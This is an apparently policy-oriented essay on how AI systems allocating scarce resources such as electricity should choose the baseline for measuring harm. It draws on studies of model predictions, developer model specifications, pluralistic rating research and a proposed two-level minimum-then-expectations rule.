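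Satisfaction rises much more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones. All four models predicted nearly the same rise everywhere, which was too small for the less developed countries and too large for the richer ones.

Suppose that moving a family up one step on the income scale actually adds 0.3 points of satisfaction in a poor country and 0.1 in a rich one, but a model predicts 0.2 in both. An AI that used these predictions to maximise total satisfaction would have no reason to prefer the poor family, although helping it would do three times as much good. The predictions are wrong because the model applies one curve to everyone, just as the logarithmic scale applied one curve to North and South.

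The models also missed most of the differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and other personal circumstances, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. They overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, so an AI relying on these predictions would underestimate how much help people there need, relative to what their own answers suggest. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan Africa partly corrected the error, but also changed its predictions for Latin America.

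Differences in how people across countries use the ten-point scale could explain some of the variation that the models missed and part of the steeper effect of income. But the models had no way to correct for this, so their flatter predictions are not evidence that they did.

### Models as allocators

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models assign a series of reading and mathematics problems to 12 recipients of unequal ability, rather than answer questions about how to assign them. Efficiency was the number of problems solved for a given cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of problems each recipient received, so equal shares would score 1.

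The models' fairness scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, compared with 0.82 for assigning problems at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency. Requiring the models to explain themselves in a single sentence made the shares more unequal, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal shares or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness scores by an average of 0.08.

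The models favoured output, and "utilitarian" is the wrong word for that. In the study, a recipient's welfare is the number of problems they get. Giving the same problems to different recipients doesn't change the total, so a utilitarian who counted each problem equally would not care who got them. If each extra problem mattered less than the one before, a utilitarian would share them evenly. The models weren't especially good at producing output either, since a simple rule of choosing from the recipients with the best record was nearly twice as efficient as the best model.

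The recipients were also small AI models, and all of them started with no problems assigned. None of them had lost anything, expected anything or fallen below a minimum, so every baseline from the electricity example would have been zero. The benchmark can show how a model trades equality against output, but it can't show which baseline the model uses to measure losses.

### How to test for a baseline

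The experiments on saving lives and on waiting time don't settle that question either, because they changed the name of a country, region or group and left the model to infer everything else. The name "Nigeria" carries associations with incomes, hospitals, life expectancy and what people there are used to. A model that gives a different answer for Nigeria could be responding to any of them. Economists had a similar problem with loss aversion, where different feelings about gains and losses can lead to the same choices.

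A better test would describe the facts and change one at a time. Suppose an AI must cut 4 hours of electricity a day from one of two districts that both get 8. In the first version, both have always had 8 hours. In the second, one had 24 hours until last month. If the model starts to protect that district, it is giving weight to local expectations. To test for a counterfactual baseline, a researcher could say that one district would have received 12 hours if the AI had not intervened. To test for an absolute minimum, the researcher could change how many hours clinics in both districts need and see whether the model starts to object to either cut.

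The researcher would have to state that homes in both districts have the same equipment. Otherwise, a model might protect the district that recently had 24 hours of electricity because its homes may have electric stoves and no generators, rather than because of its earlier supply. The researcher could also vary the size of the cut, because a model that gives the same answer whether people lose one hour or six is not measuring harm.

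Even a model that passed might behave differently in actual use. Economists use the term criterion validity for how well stated choices match real ones, and they test it by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. The equivalent test for a model compares its answers with its decisions when running a power grid or dividing a budget. Alexander and Kling could not test this, because their models never paid the tax. Since changing the writing task can shift exchange rates, a grid operator should run the test inside the grid software, with realistic outages and the instructions the AI will receive.

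## Who should choose an AI's baseline, and should it vary by decision?

Testing a model can show which baseline it uses, but choosing the right one takes a separate judgment. The company that builds the model could choose one baseline for everyone, or the people affected could set their own. The baseline could also vary by decision, so that an AI distributing emergency food would measure harm differently from one assessing damages after an oil spill.

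### One standard from the developer

With a single published standard, people could criticize the baseline, as they did the climate report's values of life, and officials would find it harder to change a verdict by rewording their question. The closest existing documents are AI companies' descriptions of how their models should behave, which leave the choice of baseline largely open.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and describes it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of its five values are relevant here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following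 relevant social norms.

A grid AI could follow all of this and still cut either district. The consequences of each cut are foreseeable, and the dispute is about what to compare them with. South's familiarity with 4-hour days is one of its circumstances, but a model could treat it as a reason to cut South or as a sign that South already has too little. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

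OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the update, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Models should instead follow a chain of command that includes OpenAI's rules and the instructions of developers and users. If a ministry told a model to measure harm from local expectations, the model would probably have to comply unless a higher rule forbade it. In practice, this leaves much of the choice of baseline to whoever deploys the model. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, such as those it makes because of local laws. A baseline that differed between countries would deserve the same openness.

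Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares guiding a model with clear rules to relying on good judgment that adapts to the context. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, though it grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. Its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, says Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the values at stake when avoiding harm, within a few hard constraints. Judgment is useful in situations that no rule anticipated. But the advantages of a rule are unusually large for baselines, because a change of wording or writing task can shift a model's exchange rates. The constitution also may not cover the relevant model. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it, which could include a model built to run a power grid.

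Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that when companies present AI constitutions as a form of governance, those documents should engage more explicitly with human rights principles. Human rights could help define an absolute minimum of welfare, but would help less with comparing losses above it.

### Standards from the people affected

Developers teach models what is harmful partly by paying people to rate text and images, and the raters often come from a narrow range of countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) investigated how much this matters. Out of 1,062 candidate records, it found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. It placed each rater in a cultural zone using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses survey answers to arrange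 countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

Their statistical model first predicted each rating from the item, the individual rater and the rater's age, gender and (where available) ethnicity. Adding the rater's cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets.

Saakyan and colleagues estimated what a narrow pool of raters would miss by dividing the map into four quadrants and looking for items that most people in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. For each quadrant with at least three raters, they estimated the probability that a majority of people there would call the item unsafe. They counted an item if it was more likely than not that one particular quadrant would have such a majority and the others would not. One such item was an angry comment about the Catholic Church,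 which all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

| Dataset | Items compared | Unsafe to one quadrant only |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE (AI-generated images) | 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 (chatbot conversations) | 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate (toxic text) | 1,562 | 11.1% |
| D3 (offensive text) | 4,453 | 10.9% |
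| Severity (harmful topics) | 66 | 3.0% |

A sixth dataset had only nine usable items. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that ignoring culture could lead developers to miss about 10 percent of unsafe items, but their percentages are shares of all items, including safe ones. Suppose that 1,000 items include 100 that only one quadrant finds unsafe and 300 that every quadrant finds unsafe. A pool without raters from that one quadrant would miss 100 items, which is 10 percent of all the items but 25 percent of the unsafe ones. The estimate also depends on the cut-off, and fell to about 3 percent when the researchers required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5.

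People within one country disagree too. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. The content of the requests explained about 27 percent of the variation in the 15,000 ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2 percent, or 7 percent once the statistical model allowed the traits to interact. Given one person's ratings of 100 requests, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 20 points, compared with 25 points when given the group's average ratings instead.

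Cultural zones are similarly limited in describing individuals. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, accounting for cultural zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by less than 5 percent on average. A developer who gave each population its own standard would therefore correct some blind spots but misrepresent many people in every population.

The developer also couldn't rely on an AI to guess the standard. Saakyan and colleagues tested four language models, and none reliably predicted how people in each quadrant would rate an item. Models the researchers trained for the purpose were somewhat better at flagging items on which quadrants would disagree, which could help a developer choose which items to ask people about first.

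Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, propose asking communities to "vernacularize" lists of harms. They take the term from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights. Community members rework a list to fit their own values and may add harms that outside experts overlooked, whereas experts translating the list look for the local equivalent of each item.

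Kennedy and Vargas Campos use misinformation in schools as their example. A general list defines the harm as giving people false beliefs. In a school, wrong answers from an AI can also damage trust between pupils and teachers, and pupils can lose a chance to change their lives through learning. Teachers may get the blame for the AI's failures. Kennedy and Vargas Campos admit that the process takes time and money, and that communities with bad experiences of earlier research may refuse to take part. They worked out the school example themselves, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that communities would produce better lists.

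In the electricity example, a general list might include "loss of an essential service". South's residents might rewrite this as spoiled vaccines and lost hours of evening study, and North's residents might rewrite it as stuck lifts and failed home medical equipment.

### What harms people, and how much they count

The rating studies show that people disagree about what is harmful. They don't show that anyone's welfare matters less. A formula can keep the two questions apart:

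*W* = Σ *g*(*uᵢ*(*x*, *cᵢ*))

*x* is the option the AI is considering, *cᵢ* is person *i*'s local circumstances, and *uᵢ* is how well that person's life would go. Local knowledge should inform *u*. If a blackout during evening prayers would upset people in South much more than people in North, South's residents are the best source on that, and the AI should count the difference. The function *g*, which turns welfare into moral weight, has no subscript because it is the same for everyone. Even a prioritarian *g* treats two equally badly off people alike wherever they live.

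An AI can break this rule without changing *g*. Suppose it records no loss for South because people there are used to 4 hours. South's residents still lose light, cooling and working hours. Leaving those losses out of *u* has the same effect as giving South's welfare no weight, though it may look like a factual report about their welfare.

The formula also suggests a limit on local authority. If the men who speak for a village say that the women at home don't need electricity during the day, the AI should ask the women, because the men are making a claim about other people's lives.

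### A baseline to suit the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should follow norms suited to its role instead of maximising people's combined preferences. One reason is that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons. Preferences also change as people learn and adapt, so an AI needs some further standard to decide which ones to serve.

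Another reason is that the preferences developers collect are often not about welfare. A rater who says which of two answers is less harmful is applying a criterion, not describing what would make their own life go better. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't justify treating the sum of these judgments as total welfare. If most raters fail to notice a kind of discrimination, it will be counted as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most directly or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

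Under one proposal, everyone with a stake in an AI system would negotiate the norms for its role. Society would then have many systems that follow different norms, rather than one that serves the preferences of humanity as a whole.

This argument supports varying the baseline by decision. A relief agency exists to meet urgent needs, so its AI should measure how far people fall below a minimum. A court that awards damages usually tries to put victims where they would have been without the wrong, which requires a counterfactual baseline. An AI that schedules routine maintenance should use residents' expectations as its baseline, since its job is to disrupt their plans as little as possible.

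But a role can be ambiguous, and then whoever writes the job description chooses the baseline. If a grid operator's job is to honour contracts, it should protect the hours it has promised to North, as Nigeria's regulator protects Band A customers. If its job is to provide a public service, it should consider the clinics in South first.

The argument is weakest when one decision affects people who live under different norms. North's residents might think a utility should keep its promises, while South's might think everyone should share a shortage equally. With separate grids, each district could have an AI that followed that district's norms. On a shared grid, the four hours have to come out of someone's supply, so the districts would have to negotiate a common norm. If supply continued unchanged until they agreed, North would keep its 24 hours and could wait without losing any supply. As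 in Nash's bargaining solution, the agreed norm might then reflect North's bargaining power more than anyone's idea of good service.

Even people in one country may apply different norms depending on whom they are judging. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a dilemma in which diverting a runaway mine train would save four miners and kill another. When asked about a robot at the switch, 79 percent said it should divert the train. When asked what engineers should program the robot to do, 65 percent said it should be programmed to divert the train. A ministry that asks residents what a grid AI should do may therefore get a different answer from one that asks how engineers should program it.

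### Minimum first, then expectations

A two-level rule would give South some protection without ignoring what North's residents have planned for. The AI first picks the option with the smallest total shortfall below an absolute minimum, *m*. If the options tie, it picks the one with the smallest total shortfall from local expectations, counting only hours above the minimum. For a district that expects *e* hours and gets *h*, the two shortfalls are

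max(0, *m* − *h*) and max(0, *e* − max(*h*, *m*))

The table applies the rule to the original choice, in which either North would drop from 24 hours to 20 or South would drop from 8 to 4. North expects 24 hours throughout.

| Minimum | South expects | If North loses 4 hours | If South loses 4 hours | The AI cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4 hours | 0 below minimum, 4 below expectations | 2 below minimum, 0 below expectations | North |
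| 4 hours | 4 hours | 0 below minimum, 4 below expectations | 0 below minimum, 0 below expectations | South |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 0 below minimum, 4 below expectations | 0 below minimum, 4 below expectations | Either |

In the first row, South's low expectations can't justify leaving its clinics without enough power. In the second, South loses the hours because it is used to having few, which was the original objection to using local expectations. The minimum stops South's supply from spiralling down to nothing, but the AI can still push South down to the minimum and keep it there.

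A small change in the minimum can also reverse the rule's decision. With a minimum of 4 hours and South expecting 4, the AI cuts South. If the minimum rises by six minutes, the AI cuts North instead, even if North would lose 19 hours rather than 4, because North would still have 5 hours and South would otherwise fall six minutes short.

A softer version would multiply each hour below the minimum by a number that someone would still have to choose, say 10, and add the result to the hours below expectations. If South expects 4 hours, cutting North scores 4, and cutting South scores 10 for every hour by which the minimum exceeds 4. The AI's choice now changes at a minimum of 4.4 hours, where the two cuts score the same, so a small error about the minimum can no longer cause a large mistake as the rule scores it. The softer version also handles uncertainty better. If there is a 30 percent chance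 that the clinics need 6 hours and otherwise 4 is enough, the expected score for cutting South is 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 6, so the AI cuts North. If the chance is 10 percent, the score is 2 and it cuts South.

Groups can also gain by overstating their expectations. When the minimum is 4 hours and South really expects 4, South can turn a certain cut into a tie by claiming to expect 8. Claiming 10 doesn't help further, because the extra two hours add equally to South's shortfall under both options. But if the AI squares each shortfall so that large ones count for more, further exaggeration does help. If South claims 10, cutting North scores 4² + 2² = 20 and cutting South scores 6² = 36, so North loses the hours.

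The AI could use metered supply instead of asking people what they expect. That would prevent exaggeration, but past cuts could lower the expected level, so the AI should use the average from before the shortage began and keep it fixed. South might still exaggerate what its clinics need in order to raise the minimum, but an engineer can check how much power a clinic's refrigerators need more easily than what people expect. The first level of the rule is therefore harder to manipulate than the second.

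### Reporting the verdict under each baseline

The AI could instead explain what each baseline implies and leave the decision to the official. In the original example, it would report that local expectations favour cutting South, while proportional losses and a six-hour minimum favour cutting North, and it would list the assumptions behind each conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a good assistant, among other things, not to pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. An official who still wanted to cut South would have to explain why South's low expectations should count against it.

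Reporting results under several baselines doesn't make the AI neutral, because somebody has to decide which baselines to include. A report with three versions of an absolute standard and one of local expectations could look like a vote of three to one. An official might also pick whichever verdict is convenient and cite the AI's report. When a power station fails, a grid AI may have only seconds to disconnect customers, which is too little time to consult anybody.

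The two approaches can work together. Before a shortage, the utility could publish what several baselines would imply for typical cuts, and residents of both districts could use this to debate the minimum, the multiplier and the expected hours. During the shortage, the AI would apply the rule they agreed on. Afterwards, it would list every cut that another baseline would have reversed, so that South's residents could see how often they had lost power because their expectations were low.
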